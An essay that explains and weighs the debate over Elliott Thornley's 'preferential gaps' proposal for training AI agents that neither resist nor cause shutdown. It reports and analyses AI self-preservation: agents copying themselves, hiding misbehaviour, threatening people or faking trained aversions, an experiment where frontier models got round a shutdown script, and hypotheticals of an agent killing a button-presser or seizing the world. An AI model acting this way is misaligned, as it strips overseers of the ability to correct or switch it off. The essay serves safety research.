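# Does choosing reveal a preference? The dispute over Elliott Thornley's preferential gaps

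## Preferential gaps and why Thornley wants them

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts on the forum LessWrong as EJT, wants to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. He proposes training them to have no preference between shutting down earlier and shutting down later, even when one option improves. Critics on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, object that an agent must always choose something, that its pattern of choices is its preferences, and that those preferences are therefore complete. Thornley replies that an agent can pick an option without preferring it, and that the test is whether it would give something up to get one option over the other.

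### The shutdown problem

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by acting: it browses the web, runs code, sends messages or moves a robot arm. Some agents are easy to switch off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could turn it off and could not stop them if it did. An agent with more knowledge of the world and better tools could resist shutdown by copying itself to another server, hiding its bad behaviour or making threats. It might also have a motive to resist. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and most other goals are also easier to achieve for an agent that is still running.

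Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. In Thornley's version, the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement, the problem would be easy, but solving it would be pointless because developers would keep building more useful agents.

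There is some evidence of the behaviour in existing systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the script and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. The effect disappeared in three leading models when researchers at DeepMind later told them how to comply, so confusion about the instructions may explain part of it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests seven newer systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5, in coding benchmarks and in logs of real developers' work.

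Thornley thinks it is worth trying to train agents that always do what people want, or at least agents with a strong aversion to tampering with the shutdown button, but he doesn't trust either approach to work. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn an aversion only to the kinds of tampering it met in training, and a sufficiently aware agent may fake the aversion until training is over. Both targets are also complicated. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not, and the distinction depends on what people want. Thornley therefore proposes training a simpler property, which concerns the structure of the agent's preferences.

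### Two ways to lack a preference

Thornley's February 2024 forum post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, defines preferences by how an agent would choose. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when offered a choice between them. It lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

X and Y can be actions, but the options that matter most here are trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one possible life of the agent. Its length is the time until someone presses the shutdown button. When the agent is uncertain what will happen, it chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories.

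Thornley then distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference by asking what happens when one option gets slightly better or worse. A sweetening of X is any option the agent prefers to X, and a souring of X is any option it prefers X to.

An agent is *indifferent* between two options when it lacks a preference between them and any sweetening or souring of either would create one. Thornley's example is a choice between two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills. You would take the first envelope if it had an extra bill, and the second if the first had a bill removed.

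An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options when it lacks a preference between them and would still lack one after at least some sweetening or souring. For example, if you are choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown, there is probably some pair of salaries at which you lack a preference and would still lack one if the clown's salary rose by a dollar. If you had valued the two careers exactly equally, like the envelopes, the extra dollar would have made you prefer being a clown.

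*Completeness* is the condition that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A single preferential gap therefore makes an agent's preferences incomplete.

These definitions are slightly unusual. Decision theorists tend to start from weak preference (roughly, finding one option at least as good as another). They say that an agent is indifferent between two options when it weakly prefers each to the other, and has a preferential gap when it weakly prefers neither. Thornley uses that scheme in the journal article but not in the post, because weak preference is awkward to define in terms of dispositions to choose. The two schemes agree if weak preference is transitive and the range of options is rich enough. In LessWrong posts, John Wentworth has used a third convention, on which an agent lacks a preference between two options when it would keep whichever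 it already has rather than trade it for the other.

### What Completeness does to the shutdown button

Thornley's case for wanting gaps rests on a short theorem. Suppose an agent's job is to make money. Let L1 be a long trajectory in which it earns $1, L2 an equally long one in which it earns $2, and S a shorter trajectory in which someone presses the button earlier. To be useful, the agent must prefer L2 to L1. Now assume Completeness, which rules out gaps. If the agent has no preference between S and L1, it must then be indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between two options prefers any sweetening of one to the other. L2 is a sweetening of L1, so the agent prefers L2 to S.

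Suppose instead that the agent has no preference between S and L2. Again it must be indifferent between them, and since L1 is a souring of L2, it prefers S to L1. Either way, it must have a preference between the short trajectory, S, and at least one of the two long ones.

The problem grows with the number of options. If we add long trajectories that earn $3, $4 and so on, the agent can still be indifferent between S and only one of them. In the journal article, Thornley considers an agent that discovers facts. It has six short trajectories, which yield from zero to five facts, and six long ones with the same range. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 short-long pairs, so it will prefer one trajectory to the other in at least thirty.

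Under some further conditions, an agent that cares about the outcome will interfere with the button. Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing, or try to cause it. The agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers, and doesn't care about tampering for its own sake. The theorem also has three more technical conditions, including transitivity. Suppose the agent would get L2 if the button stayed unpressed and S if someone pressed it, and that blocking the button would cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. If it prefers L2 to S, it will block the button. If it prefers S, it will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving, which is less dangerous but makes it a poor assistant. A Third Theorem, which also assumes Completeness, extends the worry to cases where the agent must give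 something up to tamper. It shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes do so now in order to influence the button later.

Thorstad disputes how much danger the First Theorem establishes. He points out that it describes agents that nobody has asked to shut down, whereas an agent that has been asked might take the request as a warning of catastrophe or might simply care about complying. He argues that the theorem therefore needs further assumptions about agents' beliefs and their regard for human wishes to show that catastrophic AI would be hard to switch off. He does not address the argument from Completeness, on which the case for preferential gaps depends.

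### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

Thornley's solution is to give up Completeness. He wants agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent can have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it has a preferential gap between every two trajectories of different lengths.

With preferential gaps, the money-making agent still prefers L2 to L1, because those trajectories are equally long, so it still has a reason to earn the second dollar. It also has no preference between S and L1. Under Completeness, that lack of preference implied indifference, and indifference implied a preference for L2 over S, but the first inference no longer holds. The agent has a gap between S and L1, and the improvement from $1 to $2 does not close it, so the agent has no preference between S and L2 either. The same would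 hold if the long trajectory earned a million dollars.

The comparison with accountants and clowns is less exact here. A big enough pay rise would settle most people's choice of career, but no improvement, however large, is supposed to settle the POST agent's choice between a short life and a long one. Thornley (2025) acknowledges this difference in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* and answers that if gaps are possible at all, he sees no reason why they should have a maximum size. He seems right about what is possible, but familiar human cases show only that small gaps exist, and the proposal needs unlimited ones.

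POST concerns trajectories, but real agents mostly face lotteries. In the same paper, Thornley proves that POST, with some other conditions, implies a principle he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent that satisfies this principle maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It behaves as you might if you were certain that you couldn't change your chance of dying at any given moment.

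An invented example shows how this protects the button. Suppose an agent will earn $1 if it shuts down early and $2 if it shuts down late, with even odds, and can pay 10 cents to cut the chance of early shutdown to 10%. An agent that simply maximises expected money will pay, because its expected earnings rise from $1.50 to $1.80 after the payment. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ disregards the change in the odds and compares its earnings for each shutdown time. Tampering would give it 90 cents instead of $1 if it shuts down early, and $1.90 instead of $2 if it shuts down late, so it leaves the button alone.

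The argument works only if tampering has some downside for the agent, and Thornley thinks people can arrange for it always to have at least a small one. The agent need not have good goals. An agent that wanted only paperclips would still let people turn it off if it satisfied POST and the accompanying conditions. This is the proposal's main attraction as a fallback when other safety training has failed. Thornley hopes to instil the gaps by rewarding agents for varying their choices between lengths. He also argues that agents could keep the gaps while avoiding money pumps, which are series of individually acceptable trades that leave an agent worse off by its own preferences.

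POST agents perform worse than ordinary ones, a loss that Thorstad calls a high "safety tax". He describes a simple grid game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A POST agent randomises between the short game and the long one, so it tends to collect fewer, and its shortfall grows without limit as the designer adds coins that can be reached only in the long game. Thornley could hardly avoid this loss, since he is trying not to build agents that extend their own lives whenever they have enough to gain. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents would otherwise be to resist shutdown, and Thornley and Thorstad disagree about that likelihood.

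### Two meanings of "preference"

Whether any agent could have such gaps depends partly on what a preference is, which philosophers and economists were debating long before anyone proposed POST.

On one view, a preference is a mental comparison. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that preferences in economics rank alternatives by everything the agent considers relevant to the choice. These preferences, he says, help cause choices only in combination with beliefs, so nobody can infer them from choices alone. He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony has the opposite preference but wrongly believes that Pizza Vesuvio is closed.

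The other view belongs to the revealed-preference tradition. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces this tradition to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility because nobody could observe it. In the form philosophers now debate, the theory holds that the preferences in economic models are just patterns in choice. On this view, saying that someone prefers coffee to tea means that she does, or would, choose coffee when both are on offer.

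Johanna Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) defends this second view but accepts that economists must take account of a person's beliefs when describing her options. On this approach, Tony was choosing among the restaurants he thought were open, so his choice did not reveal a preference for Bella Napoli over Vesuvio. Once the options are described properly, preference can still be a matter of choice. Thoma (2021, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*) adds a positive reason for the approach. People choose from habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and a theory that doesn't specify the mechanism can cover all of these, as well as the choices of rats and pigeons.

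Hausman and Beck both disagree. Beck argues that a theory of preferences as mental states can be just as general, as long as it defines those states by their causal role and not their inner workings. Hausman objects that a disposition to choose toast over bran flakes *if one believed both were available* is already a mental preference. But he accepts Guala's point that one can ascribe preferences, understood as dispositions that depend on beliefs, to committees, animals and robots, and he limits his own mental account to human beings, so the two sides disagree less about artificial agents than it first appears.

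Thornley's definition is of the second kind. In the February 2024 post he lists four dispositions that a preference for X over Y might involve: to choose X, to feel happier at the prospect of X, to represent X as more rewarding, and to judge X better. He adopts the first. In the 2025 paper Thornley says that he is using "preference" as a technical term and does not claim that preference in the everyday sense is only behaviour. He is concerned with whether the agent will interfere with its own shutdown, which is a question about what it does.

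Thornley agrees with his critics that choices settle what an agent prefers, so he cannot reply that the agent picked S while inwardly remaining undecided, and he does not try to. For him, the choices that count are the ones the agent would make if it faced the same pair of options repeatedly. Taking S over L2 once shows that the agent does not reliably choose L2, but it does not show that the agent prefers S.

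## The objection that an agent's choices are its preferences

Thornley's critics mostly accept that an agent could take the short trajectory, S, on one occasion and the long one, L2, on the next, but they deny that its preferences would then be incomplete. Some argue from the fact that the agent must choose, some from how its behaviour looks to an observer, and some from how we describe its options.

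### The agent has to choose something

Thornley himself stated the simplest version of this objection in February 2023, a year before he published his shutdown proposal. In *There are no coherence theorems*, written under the name EJT, he imagined a reader who thinks that preferences are nothing more than dispositions to choose. On this view, an agent that reliably chooses one option prefers it, and an agent that flips a coin or varies its choice is indifferent. Since the agent has to choose something, these cases seem to cover everything it could do, so Completeness seems to hold automatically. One commenter asked what it would mean for an agent to prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent, and added that refusing to pick is itself a choice.

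Thornley answers by sweetening one of the options. Suppose an agent varies its choice between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album. If it would reliably take the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, but still varies its choice between the egg plus a dollar and the album, it has a preferential gap and is not indifferent. Someone who thinks preferences are dispositions to choose can still recognise a gap, because the evidence for it is further choices.

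Another commenter found this pattern unnatural. The commenter argued that some procedure in an advanced agent's code or weights must settle the choice, and expected such an agent to work out which option was more valuable, at least when the stakes were high. It would be odd for the agent to choose at random between the egg and the album, still choose at random after a dollar was added to one of them, and yet always take the dollar when that was the only difference between the options. This may be true of agents that nobody has trained to have gaps, but Thornley doesn't need gaps to arise naturally, because he wants to train agents to have them.

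### The agent as a black box

Charlie Steiner made a second argument in the comments on EJT's post. He granted that an agent might have gaps somewhere in its workings but argued that they don't matter. He distinguished how an agent represents its preferences from what it appears to be doing. He was objecting to a rule Thornley proposes for agents with gaps, which forbids them to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

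Suppose an agent has gaps between A and B and between B and A-, a slightly worse version of A. It turns down A and takes B. If someone then offers it A- in exchange for B, the rule tells it to refuse, although it might have accepted if it had never turned down A. An observer sees it reliably keep B. Steiner argues that this agent has incomplete preferences and a memory, but to the observer it seems to value equally whichever options it happened to consider first. If it runs for long enough before anyone tests it, its preferences will look complete.

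Lucius Bushnaq argued more generally that decision theorists treat an agent as a black box that takes in information and produces a decision. They ask only whether its behaviour can be consistently described as maximising a utility function, and don't care whether it makes up its mind as it goes along or has a full ranking stored in a database. Another commenter said that preferring pizza without pineapple is just paying, in some range of situations, to keep pineapple off it.

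Like Thoma, Vredenburgh (2019) defends such a view, in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*. She considers two objections. The first is that a preference which is only a pattern in choices cannot explain those choices without circularity. The second is that a scientific theory should, all else equal, give causal explanations. She answers with a unificationist account of explanation, on which a theory explains choices by bringing many of them under a few patterns. If she is right, Bushnaq can ignore the mechanism, as long as the pattern he finds is simpler than a list of everything the agent did.

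Thornley first told Steiner that these were great points and that he was still working out his view. He later conceded that after a wide enough variety of past decisions an agent following his rule must act as if its preferences were complete, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen. An agent that has turned down A for B must now refuse A-, but it could still vary its choice between A and B, or between A and a slightly worse B. Until its past choices settle such comparisons, an observer who records only its inputs and outputs will find gaps, so the black-box view allows incomplete preferences even though it rules out hidden ones.

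### Wentworth's revealed gap

John Wentworth goes further and argues that the behaviour we want from a shutdownable agent reveals a gap. He looks at what the agent will spend resources on. In the example of the money-making agent, with two long trajectories, L1 and L2, and a short one, S, we want the agent to spend resources to get L2 instead of L1, so it must have a revealed preference for L2. We also want it to refuse to spend resources to move from L1 to S or from S to L1, which reveals either indifference or a gap between them. The same goes for L2 and S. As in Thornley's argument from Completeness, the agent cannot be indifferent in both cases, so there must be a gap between S and at least one of the long trajectories.

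Sami Petersen, who has worked with Thornley on the proposal, had pointed out to Wentworth that an agent's choices usually fit more than one set of preferences. Wentworth agreed, but thought the desired shutdown behaviour was specific enough that any preferences an observer assigned to the agent would have to include a gap, whatever decision procedure the agent used internally. So Bushnaq and Wentworth both infer preferences from behaviour but reach opposite conclusions.

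An agent that refuses to pay for a switch may have a preference that is too weak to justify the cost. Wentworth allows for this by requiring offers across enough different pairs of outcomes. Suppose an agent values L1 at 1, S at 1.5 and L2 at 2, and each switch costs it 0.75. It will pay to move from L1 to L2 but will never pay to move to or from S, even though its preferences are complete. Now add L3, worth 3. The agent gains 1.5 by moving from S to L3, so it will pay to avoid shutdown. Raising the value of S can't stop the agent from paying to move either to or from S, because no number is within 0.75 of both 1 and 3. If the cost of switching is fixed, even a modest range of outcomes is enough to restore Wentworth's conclusion.

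### A preference for whatever the coin picks

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the objection much harder to answer in a June 2024 review of writing on corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off). He accepts that agents can choose in the ways Thornley describes but questions what they are choosing between.

Harms says that an agent that chooses an ice cream by tossing a coin still has a preference. It wants "the ice-cream which agrees with the coin-flip". An agent that treats all outcomes as incomparable must also do something when it gets a menu, and if it takes the default every time, it has a revealed preference for the default. On his account, these agents seem to lack preferences only because we have left the coin or the default out of our description of the outcomes.

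Thornley's agents also need some way of choosing when they have a gap. Harms calls this part of the proposal a "bait-and-switch", because Thornley first says that the agent has no preference and then says how it will choose. For Harms, an agent's preferences are the pattern of its choices, even if Thornley calls part of that pattern a decision rule.

No behaviour could refute this argument. If the agent keeps varying its choice after we add a dollar to the egg, Harms can say that it still wants whichever option the coin selects. The argument depends on an old question, how finely to individuate outcomes. Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* lists this among the questions that decision theory must answer, whether people use the theory to guide, assess, or predict and explain decisions. Harms individuates outcomes very finely. If outcomes can include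 anything about how the agent chose, every possible agent has complete preferences, so saying that Thornley's agent has them is no longer informative.

That doesn't make every such redescription empty. A preference for agreeing with the coin does quite well by Vredenburgh's standard, since it covers a great many choices with one pattern, but it may still be the wrong pattern. A commenter on EJT's post recalled tossing coins over small decisions, when the difference between the likely outcomes wasn't worth the effort of thinking, and sometimes ignoring the coin after feeling sad at the result. That person plainly had no preference for agreeing with the coin. We could test an artificial agent for such a preference by seeing whether it would give anything up to follow the coin.

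### Harms's utility function

Harms also answers Wentworth directly. He considers an agent that can end up with $1, with $2 or switched off (OFF). A plus sign marks an outcome in which the agent kept the resources it could have spent on changing the result. Harms lists seven conditions meant to capture the behaviour Wentworth describes, then gives a utility function that satisfies them all. OFF is worth 0, OFF+ is worth 99, and *u* dollars are worth *u*, or *u* + 0.5 if the agent kept its resources.

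| The agent prefers | What this means in practice | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| $1+ to OFF | It won't pay to be switched off when it would earn $1 | 1.5 > 0 |
| OFF+ to $1 | It won't pay to stay on and earn $1 | 99 > 1 |
| $2+ to OFF | It won't pay to be switched off when it would earn $2 | 2.5 > 0 |
| OFF+ to $2 | It won't pay to stay on and earn $2 | 99 > 2 |
| $2 to $1+ | It will pay to earn $2 instead of $1 | 2 > 1.5 |
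| $2+ to $1 | It won't pay to earn $1 instead of $2 | 2.5 > 1 |
| X+ to X, for every X | It won't pay for nothing | 1.5 > 1; 2.5 > 2; 99 > 0 |

The function ranks all six outcomes, so the agent's preferences are complete, but the agent still refuses to pay for a change in either direction. It refuses because unspent resources are worth 0.5 to an agent that is still running and 99 to one that is off. With a fixed cost of switching, the agent stopped behaving as required at the third dollar, whereas this agent behaves as required for any whole number of dollars up to 98.

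Harms concedes that the example fails if $1000 replaces $2. The agent would then assign a value of 1000 to staying on and paying, and 99 to OFF+, so it would pay to avoid shutdown. To prevent this, a designer would have to raise the value of OFF+ or lower the value of $1000. In theory, capping the value of money below that of OFF+ would solve the problem in general.

The repair doesn't help when switching is free. The agent then keeps its resources either way, so it compares OFF+ (99) with $2+ (2.5) and turns itself off. If it has already spent its resources, it compares OFF (0) with $2 (2) and stays on. It isn't neutral about shutdown in either case. It would also sacrifice earnings for a small chance of being switched off, giving up a guaranteed $2+ for a gamble that yields OFF+ with a probability of just over 1% and $1+ otherwise.

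Harms could reply that the plus sign marks the default option, which is another meaning he gives it. There is only one default, so the agent would never have to compare OFF+ with $2+. But somebody would then have to specify the default in every situation the agent might meet, including those in which doing nothing affects the button.

He himself raises a further difficulty about gambles. With his numbers, the agent would give up $1+ for a gamble between $2 and OFF, as long as the chance of OFF was below 25%. If it refused all such gambles, it might be useless. Harms imagines an AI that is supposed to save a child from a burning building but is paralysed by the thought that anything it does might slightly affect its stop button.

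His function shows that an agent with complete preferences can refuse to spend one particular resource on influencing shutdown. But suppose the agent must also have no preference between OFF+ and $1+, or between OFF+ and $2+. Under Completeness, OFF+ would then have to be worth both 1.5 and 2.5, which is impossible. So Wentworth's conclusion still holds if we want the agent to be neutral when switching is free, as POST requires.

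### Outcomes that include the abandoned alternatives

Harms has a second construction that can deal with this case. Suppose an agent could end up with A, an improved version called A+, or B, and that it has preferential gaps between B and each of the other two. Harms replaces each outcome with a pair of what the agent gets and the set of things it could have had instead. A becomes (A, {B, A+}), B becomes (B, {A, A+}), and A+ becomes (A+, {B, A}).

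When the agent compares two pairs whose first members are incomparable, it checks whether either first member is worse than something it gave up. A is worse than A+, which the agent could have had, while B is not worse than anything it could have had, so the agent prefers getting B to getting A. Harms concludes that an agent with incomplete preferences and a sensible decision rule is, in practice, equivalent to an expected utility maximiser with preferences over whole histories.

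This rule doesn't yet produce complete preferences. It cannot rank B against A+, because neither is worse than anything the agent gave up, and Harms admits there are "fiddly details" to pin down. One way to complete the preferences is to assign a value of 1 to every outcome that is no worse than any alternative the agent gave up, and 0 to the rest. The agent is then indifferent between B and A+ and prefers both to A. If we improve B slightly, to B+, the agent can be indifferent between B+ and A+ as well. Normally that would be inconsistent with preferring B+ to B, but here getting A+ after giving up B is a different outcome from getting A+ after giving up B+. If we replace B, A and A+ with S, L1 and L2, we get an agent that has complete preferences, pursues the second dollar and is neutral about shutdown.

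Anyone who identifies preferences with choices should be uneasy about this result. A complete ranking must compare getting A+ after giving up only A and B with getting A+ after giving up only A and B+. Nobody can offer the agent that choice, because if B and B+ are both available, the agent gives up both whichever way it gets A+. The construction makes the agent's preferences complete partly by adding comparisons that its choices could never reveal.

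Replying in a comment on Harms's review, Thornley agrees that one can always reinterpret the objects of preference so that an agent trivially satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and says that this is no problem for his proposal. He worries that richer preferences may be harder to train into an agent reliably. For example, it might be hard to train an agent to spend resources in pursuit of its goals except when doing so would mean resisting shutdown.

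That worry counts against the agent that values OFF+ at 99, which would behave differently from a POST agent. It counts less against the second construction, which can leave the agent's choices the same and change only our description of them. If developers managed to train an agent with the gaps, they would already have trained the complicated preferences.

Harms also has a practical reason to count history as part of an outcome. He wants to train an AI to care about whether it has maintained a certain relationship with the people in charge of it, which depends on what happened along the way as well as how things end. He thinks of this as generalised obedience, and as a much simpler target than all of human values. He and Thornley therefore disagree about which kind of agent is easier to train, and they would still disagree if they agreed on how to describe an agent's preferences.

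## Thornley's reply that picking an option is not preferring it

Thornley accepts that an agent has to pick something, and that a theorist can find a complete ranking that fits its picks. He denies that either fact shows whether the agent would give something up to change when it is shut down.

### What one choice leaves open

Suppose a developer sees the money-making agent take the short trajectory, S, instead of L1, the long trajectory that earns $1. One choice can't show that the agent prefers S, so the developer offers the same choice many more times, wiping the agent's memory each time. Say the agent takes S in 51 trials out of 100. It has no preference between S and L1, but it could still be indifferent. The developer then replaces L1 with L2, which earns $2. If the agent now takes S in 49 trials out of 100, but takes L2 in all 100 trials when the choice is between L1 and L2, it has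 a preferential gap.

An agent that maximises utility but sometimes makes mistakes would behave differently. If it splits its choices evenly between S and L1, it presumably values them equally. It then prefers L2 to S as strongly as it prefers L2 to L1. Since it always chooses L2 over L1, it should also always choose L2 over S.

Thornley's definition can still misclassify an agent, because it depends only on whether a choice is reliable. Suppose an agent values L1 at 1, S at 1.5 and L2 at 2, and misjudges each comparison by a random amount, with every error between -1 and +1 equally likely. It will choose S over L1 75% of the time, L2 over S 75% of the time, and L2 over L1 always. By Thornley's definitions this agent has a preferential gap, although it has a complete ranking and applies it with random errors. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic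 choice*, defend the definition by saying that we are inclined to think someone who chooses X over Y 60% of the time lacks a preference, but others would say that she slightly prefers X.

The developer can detect the clumsy maximiser from its choice frequencies, since the share of S falls from 75% to 25% when L2 replaces L1. A bigger prize also works, since the agent will choose L3 over S every time if L3 is worth 3. POST requires gaps that persist however large the prize, so a developer testing for POST can keep raising the prize until any agent of this kind chooses it every time.

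Psychologists and economists can't do this so easily with people, whose gaps would usually close if the prize were large enough. Someone who answers the same question differently on two occasions may be indifferent, or she may have incomplete preferences and be choosing at random among options that no available alternative beats. Thornley and his co-authors cite several economists who argue that incomplete preferences are common in people, but inconsistent answers alone don't distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. An experimenter also has to improve one of the options and see whether the answers change.

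### A worse option on the way to a better one

Thornley uses one of Harms's examples to test the claim that an agent's preferences are the pattern of its choices. An agent has A on Monday and can keep it or swap it for B. If it swaps, someone will offer it A+, an improved version of A, on Tuesday. Thornley replaces B with A-, a slightly worse version of A. An expected utility maximiser will take A- on Monday so that it can get A+ on Tuesday. If choosing is preferring, the agent prefers A- to A. But it would choose A over A- if there were no later offer. Similarly, you might swap a working phone for a broken one if a shop was giving away new phones in exchange for broken ones.

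Harms could say that the agent was really choosing between keeping A and a plan that ends with A+. That is right, but it means Monday's swap is not evidence about how the agent compares A with A-.

In a later exchange in *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, Harms tried to restate Thornley's view in his own words. He agreed that we can learn nothing from the swap alone, and noted that the agent might simply like swapping. He also wrote that defining preferences as whatever the agent chooses in a given situation gets us no closer to predicting when it will give something up to avoid shutdown. Thornley called this a good summary, adding only that choices do support predictions once we specify what the agent's preferences are between.

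The agent that wants whichever ice cream agrees with the coin has no reason to pay the shop assistant a dollar to use a coin weighted towards vanilla, because its ice cream will agree with the coin either way. Now replace the two flavours with a short life and a long one. If the agent's only preference between them is to get the one the coin picks, it has no reason to pay for a coin weighted towards the long one. It will still let people press the shutdown button, even if we call its preferences complete.

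The argument that Completeness makes agents dangerous works only if an agent will give up at least a little to make the outcomes it prefers more likely. Critics who stretch "preference" to cover every choice can no longer assume this, so we can't conclude anything about shutdown from their claim that every agent has complete preferences.

### An agent that always takes the default

Thornley's own definition doesn't involve paying either. Consider an agent that always takes the default, whether that is S or L2. If we keep the default fixed, the agent reliably chooses it and so has a preference for it, which reverses when we change the default. If we vary the default from trial to trial, the agent has no preference. Thornley's definition doesn't specify which test to use. We could also treat S-as-default and S-as-alternative as different options, but that is the kind of redescription Harms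 recommends.

The agent never gives anything up to leave the default, so it is harmless as long as the default is to leave the button alone. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post that uses Wentworth's convention, gets this case right. It rejects random choice as a test of preference and asks instead whether the agent would give up one option to gain the other. By that test, the default-taker has no preference, but an agent that chooses at random and bribes people to bias the outcome does have one.

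Thornley allows that one could reasonably include the refusal to pay in the definition. His own version has a practical advantage, because a trainer can count how often an agent chooses each length of life and reward it for variety without having to specify a default. But he then needs a further argument to show that an agent that varies its choices won't pay to influence them.

### Random choice without neutrality

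Commenters on the shutdown proposal described agents that choose at random for reasons other than a preferential gap. One mentioned Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options of unknown value, such as slot machines. The agent wants money but doesn't know which machine pays best, so it keeps a range of estimates for each machine, draws one estimate at random from each range, and plays the machine with the highest draw. The commenter pointed out that this procedure is random and departs from expected utility theory, even though the agent's preferences are not incomplete.

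Thornley replied that random choice is enough for a lack of preference in the relevant sense, since an agent with a preference would reliably choose the option it preferred. That follows from his definition, but it doesn't address an agent that varies between short and long lives because it is unsure which would earn more. Such an agent would stop varying once it found out, and it might benefit from finding out. Thornley gives a better answer elsewhere in the proposal, where he notes that trainers can use environments in which the agent knows exactly what each action leads to, so uncertainty about the outcomes can't explain its random choices.

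Another commenter described an agent in a complicated world that reaches a prompt halfway through each run, where it can end the run or continue for ten more steps. Short and long runs call for different plans, so an agent rewarded for variety will do best by choosing a length at random at the start and planning for it. If a man standing beside the prompt sometimes pressed one of its buttons at random, he would ruin the agent's plans, which gives the agent a reason to kill him.

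This objection is serious because the agent is acting reasonably. Someone might toss a coin between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, book a hotel in Rome, and then sensibly pay to stop the airline sending her to Oslo. A real POST agent wouldn't care about the wasted hotel, but an agent that picks a length early and defends it would get the same reward for variety.

Thornley called this a good point and compared it to I. J. Good's theorem that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before deciding. Here the information is how long the agent will run. He proposed looking at the final layer of the agent's neural network when it reaches the prompt. If one action is much more strongly activated than the others, the agent has already decided. Trainers could then adjust the network directly so that "yes" and "no" are equally active at the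 prompt. This would stop the agent from deciding early and sticking to that decision. It might not stop the agent from steering towards or away from prompts, which would also affect how long it ran.

Charlie Steiner raised a related case. An agent collects paperclips, and its best strategy is to buy them if it will run for a short time, build factories if it will run for longer, and try to take over the world if it will run for longer still. He asked what Thornley's training would teach this agent. Thornley answered that, in a predictable environment, it would choose at random how long to run and then make as many paperclips as it could in that time. If the environment is unpredictable, he expects that the agent would not give up anything to change the odds of running for each length of time.

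### From random choice to refusing to pay

Thornley raises a version of this worry in a footnote to the shutdown proposal. A neural network is deterministic. It produces a list of numbers, a function turns those numbers into probabilities, and the system then draws an action at random. Because the randomness enters only at the last step, it may seem to reveal little about what the agent wants. Thornley first answers that random choice counts as a lack of preference on his definition, however the machine produces it. He admits that this is a dissatisfying point about words, and that it leaves open the important question of whether the agent will give something up to shift the probabilities.

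Thornley thinks ordinary training will teach the agent a general rule against paying to shift probabilities between options it chooses between at random. For example, an agent that fetches coffee might face two identical cups, where nobody has any reason to train it to prefer the left one. A barista will hand it either cup with a probability of 50%, and the agent bribes him to raise the chance of the left cup to 90%. This wastes its user's money, so the agent gets a lower reward. After enough cases like this, Thornley expects the agent to stop paying for such changes in general, including changes to its chance of shutting down early.

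The step from cups to shutdown is doubtful, because the user doesn't care which cup she gets but often cares how long her agent runs. Thornley says that, ideally, we would like an agent to prefer a long life of responsible work to an early shutdown, and that he avoids training this preference because it might generalise badly. An agent trained on coffee might learn not to spend money on differences that don't matter to its user. That is the right rule for cups, but it is unclear how it applies to shutdown.

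Thornley and colleagues call the principle ILPACS, for "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Suppose lottery X yields X1, X2 and so on, and lottery Y yields Y1, Y2 and so on. The probabilities differ between the lotteries, but none is 0 or 1. The agent has no preference among the Xs, finds each X at least as good as the corresponding Y, and prefers at least one X to its corresponding Y. Under ILPACS, the agent then prefers lottery X to lottery Y, however the probabilities differ.

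Like Neutrality+, ILPACS implies that the agent won't pay 10 cents to cut its chance of early shutdown, because paying would leave it worse off whether it shut down early or late. This also answers the worry that an agent trained to choose at random would resist shutdown half the time. Such an agent chooses at random between lives of fixed, different lengths, but resisting only changes the odds of early shutdown, and ILPACS rules out resisting whenever it would leave the agent worse off in this way.

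The paper's most ambitious argument for ILPACS is that agents who violate it waste resources. Suppose an ice-cream shop lets you choose between vanilla and mint on Mondays, but on Tuesdays the spin of a wheel decides, with even odds. You toss a coin on Mondays, and on Tuesdays you pay a dollar to raise the chance of vanilla to 90%. If you go equally often on each day, you get vanilla 70% of the time. You could get the same mixture and save a dollar a week by choosing vanilla on 90% of Mondays and leaving the wheel alone on Tuesdays. Thornley and colleagues prove that whenever an agent pays to shift probability between options it chooses between at random, it could have made the same shift for nothing by changing how often it picks each option when it can choose freely.

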